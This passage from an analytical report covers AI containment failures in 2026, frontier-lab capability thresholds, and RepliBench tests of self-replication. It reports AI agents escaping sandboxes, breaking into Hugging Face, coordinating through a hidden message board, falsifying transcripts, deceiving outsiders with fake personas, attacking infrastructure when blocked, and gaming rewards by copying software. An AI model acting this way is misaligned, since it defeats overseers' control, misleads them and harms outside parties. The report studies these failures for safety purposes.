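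The failure to detect the agents' activity is perhaps more damning than their escape. Hugging Face discovered and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems, and investigators linked it to the break-in only the next day. By then the agents had been getting onto the internet for about 11 days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people handling the outage on 5 July did not understand the significance of the message board, which colleagues had seen in May.

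The agents also tried to falsify the record. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings may both be true, because a transcript differs from a protected log, but an operator would want to know which one staff will read during an emergency.

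### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic's case involved much less ingenuity than OpenAI's. Siddik (2026) notes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that an outside supplier ran the test environment. The prompt described an offline simulation, but the environment had live internet access, and models reached the systems of real organisations on three occasions. A model that believed the prompt would have had no reason to think its targets were real. Anthropic had only an instruction where it thought it had an enforced limit. The company disclosed the incidents in July and blamed human error involving an evaluation partner, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

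The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had trouble when it tested the two companies' models. Harvard Gazette reports that agents invented online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. The people being deceived were not part of the test. An agent that can send messages can deceive people outside a test without breaking out of the computer it runs on.

There is less evidence about Meta and Google. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who formerly led technical work on AI security at Meta, lists Meta among the organisations that had similar incidents within about a year. He doesn't say when the Meta incident happened or what damage it did. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green mentions in passing that Google "coaxed" its Gemini model into mild attacks on some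 websites. If "coaxed" is accurate, the Google case is mainly evidence of what the model can do, and weaker evidence of what it does without being asked.

Incidents continued after the companies had good reason to be careful. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but stopping it took much longer. Green adds that outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites, and Anthropic made another disclosure about unintended model actions on 9 October.

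Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this list, because it includes only incidents that companies found and chose to publish or that outsiders traced. Most developers also have not published how many runs finished without incident. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Gazette that the companies deserved credit for disclosing their incidents, but that outsiders couldn't fully verify the accounts. The list does show that containment has failed at several organisations, including two of the best funded, and that others sometimes learned of the failure before the operator did.

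### Bad configuration or growing ability?

Many people who work in computer security think these incidents were avoidable. Saxe says the industry knew an escape could happen and didn't take the basic measures that would have prevented it. He compares the security culture inside AI companies to that of a graduate student laboratory. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that many sandboxes are so poorly built that escaping from them proves little. He thinks a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of the OpenAI incident.

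He recommends scoring each part of a sandbox from 0 to 4. At 0, nothing enforces that part's limit, and at 1, the agent's program can ignore it. At 2, software enforces a limit that the program can't bypass but an operator could change. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces the limit irreversibly, and at 4, the limit is built into the structure of the system. Anthropic's supposedly offline simulation would score 0 for its network boundary, but a customer told only that the agent ran "in a sandbox" wouldn't know that.

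OpenAI's lapses were also fairly ordinary. Staff received an alert in June and let the test continue. After the July outage, Green writes, the company rebuilt the affected service without installing a security update that had been available for weeks.

The same lapses also support the opposing argument. Large organisations always have some, and most are never exploited because no attacker has time to look for them all. OpenAI's technical report warns that a group of agents may find the one misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment, and that changes to a working system keep introducing new ones. OpenAI's agents also used flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about. Better configuration might have limited the damage, but nobody could have removed those flaws beforehand.

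*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test that supports this view. The tester had expected a version of GPT-5.6 specialised for security work to escape from a virtual machine, but was struck by how often it succeeded. The conclusion was that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a capable agent of this kind. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's experience, described earlier, that standard isolation software held up in its products, because Anthropic was describing products in use, while the tester wanted to see whether the agent could get out.

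A hypothetical calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a test environment has 20 faults, any one of which would let an agent out, and a weak agent has a 1% chance of finding each. It escapes about 18% of the time. An agent with a 20% chance of finding each fault escapes about 99% of the time. If engineers now fix 15 of the faults, the weak agent's chance drops to about 5%, which many companies would accept for a low-risk test. The strong agent still escapes about two times in three. (These figures assume that the agent finds each fault independently of the others.)

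The security specialists are right that repairs help, and repairs would have helped OpenAI. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes roughly this position. It argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling agents takes more than applying 30-year-old security practice. As agents improve, the methods will have to improve too, and the essay expresses cautious optimism that they can with enough investment.

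The 20 September case is modest evidence against the simplest version of the misconfiguration argument, because an agent escaped after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its systems under intense scrutiny. But two months may not be long enough to repair a large research environment. A better test will be whether escapes become rarer over the next year while the models keep getting stronger.

People also disagree about how much warning there will be next time. AI as Normal Technology finds it encouraging that the incidents became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at covering their tracks. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. The July agents left an enormous trail and OpenAI still took 11 days to notice, so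 it is hard to be confident about noticing an agent that leaves a smaller one.

### Can isolation be enough?

Green argues that even a sandbox no agent could break might not be enough, because agents in separate sandboxes can influence one another through anything they share. In a passage Willison quotes, he points out that OpenAI's agents left instructions for each other in a shared service, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did.

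OpenAI's post describes one such exchange. An agent considering whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote in its reasoning that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

Green compares this with a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. A worm made of text would need a message that changes what an agent does and an agent that passes the message on. Green thinks the email, workplace chat and shared documents that personal assistants use could spread such a message as well as the shared store of software packages that OpenAI's agents had. He notes that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but that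 nobody has yet seen such a worm outside a laboratory.

Sandboxes are still useful. Cutting the shared channel would have stopped OpenAI's agents from pooling their discoveries, and an agent that received a harmful message would still have only the access its own sandbox allowed. But an operator who checks each sandbox separately can miss the risk. If 1,000 agents each have a little access to a different system, a message that spreads to all of them can affect all 1,000 systems. So the operator also has to assess what the agents could affect as a group.

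Containing a group of agents is straightforward when they don't need to communicate. It is much harder for products meant to read messages from other people, some of whom will also be using agents.

### What tight containment costs

An agent with no access to anything is easy to contain but can do little except talk. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, advice from the consultancy Thoughtworks on an open-source personal agent, warns readers not to look for a magic sandbox that avoids this trade-off. An owner who chooses a sandbox is deciding what the agent may access, and therefore what they are prepared to lose.

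Thoughtworks, borrowing a rule of thumb from Willison, says an agent becomes especially dangerous when it combines untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. An email agent has all three, since strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private correspondence, and the agent can send messages. It would be of little use if it couldn't read new messages, see old ones or send replies.

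OpenAI faced the same pressure in its research environment. Its agents needed to install software packages to do their tasks, so the company gave them an internal service that could fetch packages from the internet. The service became the agents' main way out of the environment. Removing it earlier would have closed that route, but the tasks required it. OpenAI removed the service after the incident, and says its controls had balanced security against usefulness according to the threat as it then understood it.

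Tight limits can also cause trouble. In May, one OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on linked documents, but a network limit stopped it from opening them. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around the limit and attacked the internal service while doing so. A few days later, another agent, which was missing a scientific data file, left the first message asking other agents for it.

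One easy improvement would be to let the agent report that it is stuck when a limit makes a task impossible, and to reward it if the report is true. OpenAI names the lack of a "safe exit" as a cause of the July incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning they did on a task, the more likely they were to use the message board. Persistence makes an agent valuable but also hard to contain, so a developer would have to train it to stop at a boundary without also training it to give up on hard problems.

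Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Siddik reports that Hugging Face wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety systems blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A company that might need such models in an emergency should probably arrange access beforehand.

### Training, testing and ordinary use

The right balance depends on the agent's current use. An escape during training can change the model itself, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including cheating that nobody notices. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a piece of software had obtained the original and copied it, and had received a high reward for doing so. In one of the training runs behind the July model, agents probed their surroundings more often as training continued.

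OpenAI also reports that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the earlier one was available, which it thinks probably made the idea more obvious to them. If so, deleting the earlier board did not remove what the agents had learned from it. After a breach during training, the developer may need to repair the model as well as the sandbox, and may have to discard the affected version.

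In testing, by contrast, developers must sometimes remove safeguards to get a useful result. If a classifier stops a model from attempting an attack, the test measures the classifier rather than the model's abilities. Without those safeguards, containment depends almost entirely on the sandbox, even though the agent's assigned task is to find flaws in software. That makes testing a very demanding use of containment, but tight restrictions also have relatively few drawbacks in a well-designed test, because the agent has no customers to serve and can work with copies of the few things it needs.

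Siddik recommends that testers first write down the scope of a test and every tool, credential and route to the outside that the agent will have. They should try those routes themselves before the run, record the network traffic, and decide in advance who can pause the test and who must notify anyone affected. These are ordinary precautions, and trying the network connection alone might well have revealed the mistake in Anthropic's test environment.

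The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all happened in training or testing, so they are weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would break out. In ordinary use, the agent has usually completed its safety training and the developer's other safeguards are switched on. OpenAI stresses that its July test used different settings from its products. But customers want their agents to have far more access, and strangers can send those agents text.

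Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that once required a person or even a team, the benefits lost by not using them outweigh the risk, provided that the products can be made safe enough. A company can act on that argument and still limit what an agent is allowed to do at first. For example, an email agent could draft replies for a person to send, so that it can't contact outsiders directly. This safeguard depends on the person reading the drafts. Anthropic's users approved nearly every request they saw, which suggests that the person would not read them carefully after the first few weeks.

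## Which capabilities would justify restricting deployment, and where is the line drawn?

Developers restrict a whole model only for a few capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, and each company largely decides for itself which ones count.

### Choosing what to track

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these five criteria partly on a framework by Meta. For each criterion, the table gives one ability that meets it and one that doesn't.

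| Criterion | What it requires | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to severe harm | Guiding a novice through making a known biological weapon | Forecasting the weather unusually well |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Helping to build a nuclear weapon |
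| Severe | The harm could reach thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Designing a new, highly contagious pathogen | Writing fake product reviews |
| Net new | The same kind of person could not have done it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Letting a novice do what only specialists could do before | Summarising a chemistry textbook |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right | Speeding up AI research faster than people can keep track of | Gradually replacing office workers |

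Most of these examples are illustrations, but OpenAI itself discusses nuclear weapons. It says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and that anyone trying to build them also faces physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. So it has placed nuclear and radiological risks on a second list, for capabilities that need more research before it can track them. OpenAI sensibly requires tracked capabilities to be measurable, because nobody can know when to act on a threshold they can't measure. But whether a capability can be measured has nothing to do with how dangerous it is, so its absence from the tracked list is weak evidence that it is safe.

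Whether a risk is net new depends heavily on how specifically it is described. States could make biological weapons long before 2021, so "a biological attack" isn't net new, but "a biological attack by one person with a basic technical background" probably is. OpenAI's wording accounts for this by including the scale, the cost and the kind of person involved. However, a developer could still change whether a risk counts as net new by describing it more or less specifically.

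The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes harms that society has time to deal with. If AI gradually replaces office workers, for example, governments can retrain people or pay them benefits. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but slow harms can become irreversible before anyone acts, and it may be hard to tell at the start which ones will.

OpenAI judges that three capabilities meet all five criteria: helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. Unlike the other two, faster AI research doesn't directly hurt anybody. OpenAI tracks it because new capabilities and their risks might arrive faster than the company could identify and deal with them.

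### The parts of a threshold

OpenAI sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

For testers to use those descriptions, a threshold has to specify who acts, what help they get from the model, what they could have done otherwise, and what they achieve. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies all four. A model meets it by giving a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful assistance compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021, enabling them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Changing any of the four parts would move the threshold. As written, a model that helps only experts stays below it, however much it helps them.

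Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also has two thresholds for these weapons, abbreviated CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | Who acts | Help from the model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice | Meaningful assistance | Tools of 2021 | Makes a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model with no person involved | Makes the expert's work possible, or does all the work | No date given | The expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish |
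| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help | No date given | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploy it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists | Best AI models of 2023 | Design and deploy a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |

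The companies' lower thresholds are similar but not identical. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous substance, but gave no useful help with spreading it, would meet OpenAI's High threshold but might not meet CB-1, which also covers deploying the weapon.

The upper thresholds differ more. If a model could run laboratory equipment by itself and produce a well-known regulated pathogen, OpenAI would class it as Critical because no person had to intervene. Under Anthropic's policy, the same model would presumably meet CB-1 but fall short of CB-2, because the pathogen isn't new. Two models are therefore not necessarily equally safe just because each is below its own company's upper biological threshold.

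Under CB-2, a tester can ask whether a team with the model does as well as a team that has recruited a leading specialist. "Meaningful assistance" gives a tester much less guidance. Anthropic has changed the wording, however. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

Google DeepMind includes the size of the harm in its threshold. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it would give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is closer to what people ultimately care about, though it is harder to test. An experiment can show whether novices do better with a model's help, but to work out the expected harm, a developer must also estimate how many people would try to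 cause it.

### Attacks on computer systems

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyberattack if it removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model with tools reaches the Critical level if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

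The High wording does not specify who acts, but OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules, refers to uplift for small organisations. The actor matters because a model could transform what a gang of five can do while adding little to what an intelligence agency can already do.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 document, calls the High threshold vague. It also objects that the threshold requires a model to automate attacks, when a model might become frightening earlier by making human attackers far more productive. Suppose five criminals with a model could attack as many companies as fifty could without it, but one of them had to direct every step. The model would not have automated a whole attack, but OpenAI says that a model may remove bottlenecks "including by" automating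 attacks, which suggests that there are other ways to remove them. The critic's reading is therefore probably too strict, though the wording is vague if careful readers can disagree about such a case.

The same commentary describes the Critical threshold as extremely high. OpenAI decided that a model had reached the threshold less than 17 months after publishing it. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The published evidence included flaws that Astra had found in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Deciding that this evidence extended to "many" critical systems took judgement, because OpenAI has not said how many systems count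 as many.

OpenAI applied its April 2025 framework to Astra despite having already decided to revise it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company said it needed a broader approach that took account of the environments in which models operate. Its 18 November account described new safety cases and reviews, but the 2025 thresholds appear to be the latest it has published.

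Anthropic's main thresholds concern weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but it still held back Claude Mythos Preview. A company can restrict a model that hasn't crossed a formal threshold, although this makes its decisions harder for outsiders to predict.

### AI that speeds up AI research

For AI research, OpenAI sets the High level at an impact equivalent to giving each of its own researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At the Critical level, the model can fully automate the research. OpenAI would consider this level reached if it had an agent that outperformed human research scientists, or if producing a new generation of models took a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months.

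Anthropic also gives two ways to reach its threshold. One is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $100 million a year, models that did the same work for $500 million would count.

The other route is a doubling of the rate of progress, which under the policy means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. Suppose developers normally get three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two normal years are then worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), and a company that had doubled its rate of progress would achieve that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends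 on other things, such as computing power.

Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI, and with the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

OpenAI's framework gives four weeks as an example of how long a new generation of models would take at its Critical pace, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. If the 2024 pace doubled, a generation would take 10 weeks, which could meet Anthropic's threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also separates a substantial acceleration of AI progress from full automation of a research team's work, so a company may reach a dangerous pace while it still employs many researchers.

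NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase. The researchers disagreed with one another on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail they could publish.

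This isn't quite the doubling that the policy describes, because METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, when AI may already have been speeding up the work. If so, the increase over a world without AI help would be more than twofold. But progress on well-specified tasks may overstate general progress, because such tasks are the easiest to train a model on.

On 10 November, Anthropic told the American financial regulator that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points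 out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

He is right, and the policy does say "observe or expect". But this is a strange capability threshold. If the company can cross it without any model having done so, testing one model can't settle whether it has been crossed. Acting on a forecast gives Anthropic some time to prepare, which seems worth the loss of clarity. OpenAI wrote in September that "fully autonomous" self-improvement was not happening yet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

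### Why manipulation is different

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now handles it by other means, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. The framework adds that persuasion does not meet its criteria for inclusion, and that many of the problems it raises need solutions from society.

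OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework nevertheless covers harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and other organised campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But it sets no levels for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI thinks it can deal with many of these risks better by monitoring how people use a model after release than by testing it beforehand.

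An influence operation may become visible only when somebody sends thousands of persuasive messages from false accounts, because one such message looks much like another. The same persuasive skill in a model might help a charity raise money or help a government deceive voters, so testing the skill alone would not reveal much about the harm. Google DeepMind has taken a different view since September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

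In June 2026, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money (Hackenburg et al., 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). These results make it harder to dismiss persuasion as too immature to measure.

On OpenAI's criteria, persuasion therefore now looks measurable. It may also be net new, since even experts did worse, and a model can talk to far more people at once than a canvasser. Severity is much less clear, because nobody has shown how larger donations would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It's also unclear whether the harm would be irremediable, since people can correct a false belief but can't easily rerun an election a year later. The study is a good reason to put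 persuasion on the list of capabilities that need more research, but it doesn't by itself justify withholding a model.

### How much harm is severe?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The financial threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework is at least 200 times lower. That framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

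The figures differ because the lower ones belong to the document that satisfies legal requirements, while the higher ones reflect what OpenAI itself regards as the most serious risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

The capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are practically the same in both documents, even though one uses lower figures to define severe harm. The middle tier in the governance document repeats the High threshold, with the same novice and the same 2021 tools, and the top tier repeats the Critical threshold. There may be an innocent explanation, because a novice who can make a known weapon might kill 60 people or 6,000, and the same capability could be the right warning sign for both. But the match suggests that OpenAI did not calculate its capability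 thresholds from either definition of severe harm.

Anthropic's general definition of catastrophic risk covers the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figure. Anthropic deals with the numerical definitions in laws such as California's in separate documents. Leaving out a figure avoids an arbitrary cut-off but makes it hard for others to judge whether a particular risk is large enough to count.

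### Working backwards from tolerable harm

A developer or government could draw the line more systematically by first setting a risk threshold, which is a level of expected or possible harm that it does not want to exceed. It could then work out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that level.

Suppose that ten groups a year try to carry out a biological attack. Without a model, each has a 0.1% chance of success. With one, each has a 1% chance. A successful attack kills 10,000 people. All these figures are invented, and the calculation is:

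additional expected deaths = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × deaths per success

10 × (0.01 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 900 a year

The harm would be uneven from year to year, which the average doesn't show. In most years no attack would succeed and nobody would die, but the chance of at least one successful attack in a year would rise from about 1% to nearly 10%.

Suppose that society will tolerate 100 additional expected deaths a year from this source. Dividing 100 by the ten attempts and the 10,000 deaths gives 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, so the success rate may rise from 0.1% to at most 0.2%. The capability threshold is then a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success, and the model in the example is far above it.

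The same calculation can show how good the safeguards have to be if the developer releases the model anyway and relies on them to stop it from helping attackers. Assuming an attacker who gets no help still has the original 0.1% chance, the safeguards have to work in eight out of nine attempts to bring the expected deaths down from 900 to 100. This is a clearer requirement than saying that safeguards should be "robust".

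Nobody knows the inputs. Biological attacks are so rare that the historical record is a poor guide to how many people would try in a given year, or how often they would succeed without AI. Nobody can run a realistic, ethical experiment to measure the success rate with a model, and even if they could, telling a 0.1% success rate from a 0.2% one would take more than 20,000 people in each group by the usual statistical methods. Developers instead test parts of the task and guess how success at those parts relates to success at the whole.

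The number of deaths per attack matters just as much. If a successful attack killed 1,000 people instead of 10,000, the model in the example would cause 90 additional expected deaths a year and fall just within the limit. If an attack killed a million, even a rise from 0.1% to 0.102% would exceed the limit. Experts could easily disagree by that much, since the same threshold covers both a poison that stays in one building and a disease that spreads around the world.

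A model may also lead more people to try. Suppose it raises the success rate only to 0.2%, which seemed acceptable under the calculation, but the number of attempts doubles to 20. Expected deaths then rise by 300 a year, from 100 to 400. The formula above leaves out this effect because it assumes the number of attempts stays the same.

The tolerance of 100 deaths is a choice, not a scientific quantity, and it should depend partly on what people gain from the model. A system that helps researchers cure a common disease might save far more than 100 lives a year. Anthropic says its risk reports will explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. That is a sensible question, but the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. It is also uncomfortable for a company to publish how many deaths it finds acceptable.

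The calculation is still useful because it helps people identify what they disagree about. If one expert thinks a model is safe because few people would attempt an attack, and another thinks it is dangerous because a single attack could kill millions, they can at least look for evidence on the point in dispute. But the result is best treated as a range, because a developer that reports only a single figure is claiming to know much more than anyone does.

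### Vague words and old baselines

Few developers publish anything like this calculation. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) rated twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a quantitative risk tolerance.

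Those scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a poor framework might still be careful in practice, or the reverse. Still, the lack of a stated risk tolerance is a serious gap, because a reader can't tell whether "meaningful assistance" refers to a risk of ten deaths a year or ten thousand.

OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline and Anthropic a 2023 one, and comparisons with both also become harder to make as time passes. A tester can stop people from using a chatbot during an experiment, but can't remove what they have learned from chatbots since the baseline year.

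Updating the baseline every year can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous one, and the threshold is a doubling. The fourth model will cross the threshold if testers use a fixed baseline, because four increases of 20% multiply the chance by about 2.07, but no model will ever cross it if they compare each one only with its predecessor.

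The case for a current baseline is that restricting a model achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI therefore considers what other companies' models already make possible. Its framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. A good compromise would be to use the fixed baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous and the current one to decide whether a restriction would help. If the current baseline were used for both, several companies could each excuse themselves by pointing to the others.

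Thresholds can become outdated as their baselines do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates from December 2023. The 2025 revision added selection criteria and changed the categories, but it came well before the company had agents that could break into another firm's systems.

Developers can reasonably defend some vagueness because they don't know in advance which tests will be informative. Anthropic says that AI is developing too fast for it to specify those tests in detail, so it asks developers to make a strong overall argument for safety. OpenAI sets levels of performance on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. A rigid rule would misjudge a model that did well on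 a test because the answers were in its training data, or badly because the testers didn't give it the right tools.

Judgement can also make a company more cautious than a rule would. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI did this with Astra in early August, more than three weeks before the firm finding.

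But the people making these judgements can be wrong about their own models. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The people making the judgement also work for a company that loses money when it delays a release. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would like outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

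Companies could remove much of the vagueness without giving up judgement. Before testing a model, a developer could publish a few worked examples of results that would cross the threshold and results that would not. The case of the five criminals who do the work of fifty would be a good one to include. The developer could still decide differently later, but it would have to explain why.

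## When does autonomous action at scale become a danger in itself?

The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are mostly based on how much a model helps someone. A model that can act for a long time without direction makes each of those capabilities more dangerous, because nobody skilled has to supervise the work. Such a model may also be dangerous without those capabilities, since an agent that can keep itself running could continue after everyone wants it to stop.

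In the earlier example, five criminals can do the work of fifty, but only if one of them directs every step. If each attack takes 20 hours of that person's time, the gang can manage about two a week. If an agent can do the whole job, the gang is limited only by how much computing power it can pay for. Running 1,000 copies at once would then produce ten successful attacks, even if only 1% of the copies succeed.

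The need for people is also a safeguard of sorts. A criminal who needs 50 accomplices has to find them, pay them and trust them not to talk, and some will refuse. If one copy of a model goes along with a request, the others probably will too. (They don't always behave alike: most of OpenAI's agents took no part in the attack on Hugging Face.)

A developer can most easily argue that a misaligned model is safe when the model can't carry out the harm on its own. Once the model has that autonomy, the developer has to rely on arguments about its behaviour, oversight or containment, which are all harder to establish.

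### What an agent would need to survive on its own

The most worrying version of this danger is autonomous replication, in which an agent copies itself to new computers, obtains resources and keeps running without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which introduces tests for this ability, says the consequences could range from something like a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and warns that the damage may be especially hard to reverse.

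Such an agent would have to carry out long sequences of actions and recover from its own mistakes without a programmer's help. Researchers have measured this ability separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2023 the best models completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and that by mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

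The agent would also need a copy of its own weights. With a closed model, that means getting a very large file past the developer's security. An open model removes this obstacle, and the institute cites outside estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones. It would be far easier for an agent to copy just its harness and instructions and keep sending requests to the developer's service, but the developer can stop this by closing the account.

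The agent would also need money and computing power. A large model needs expensive hardware, which the agent would have to rent or steal. Renting requires funds and often an identity check. Businesses are already giving agents some of the necessary access for legitimate reasons. The institute examined over 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services and found that new releases increasingly let agents carry out transactions rather than just look up information.

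Once a copy was running, it would have to persist, which means keeping its access to the computer and avoiding people trying to shut it down. Copies wouldn't need to coordinate, but it would help, because they could share money, discoveries and warnings. RepliBench has no separate category for coordination, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses collusion as a separate risk area, alongside self-replication. The best evidence on coordination so far is probably the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July.

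### What RepliBench measured

The institute designed RepliBench by working backwards from successful replication, breaking down what an agent would have to do until each part could be tested. The result was 20 evaluations comprising 65 tasks, in four groups: obtaining weights, obtaining resources, copying the agent onto new computers, and persisting there. One task requires the agent to open an account with a cloud computing company, and another requires it to create a copy of itself that can in turn copy itself. All the tests ran in a sandbox, with simulated banks and cloud companies where possible.

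The institute first tested seven models. The best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine of them when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

That is a generous way of scoring, because a model with a 7% chance on each attempt has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Whether it is too generous depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that fails to open an account can try again with another company, but one that sets off an alarm while copying its weights may not get a second attempt.

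The models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as using a cloud company's website or making a cryptocurrency payment. They persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled with stronger protections around model weights and with setting up copies that would keep running. The institute expected later models to do much better on the identity check, because image generation had improved since the tests.

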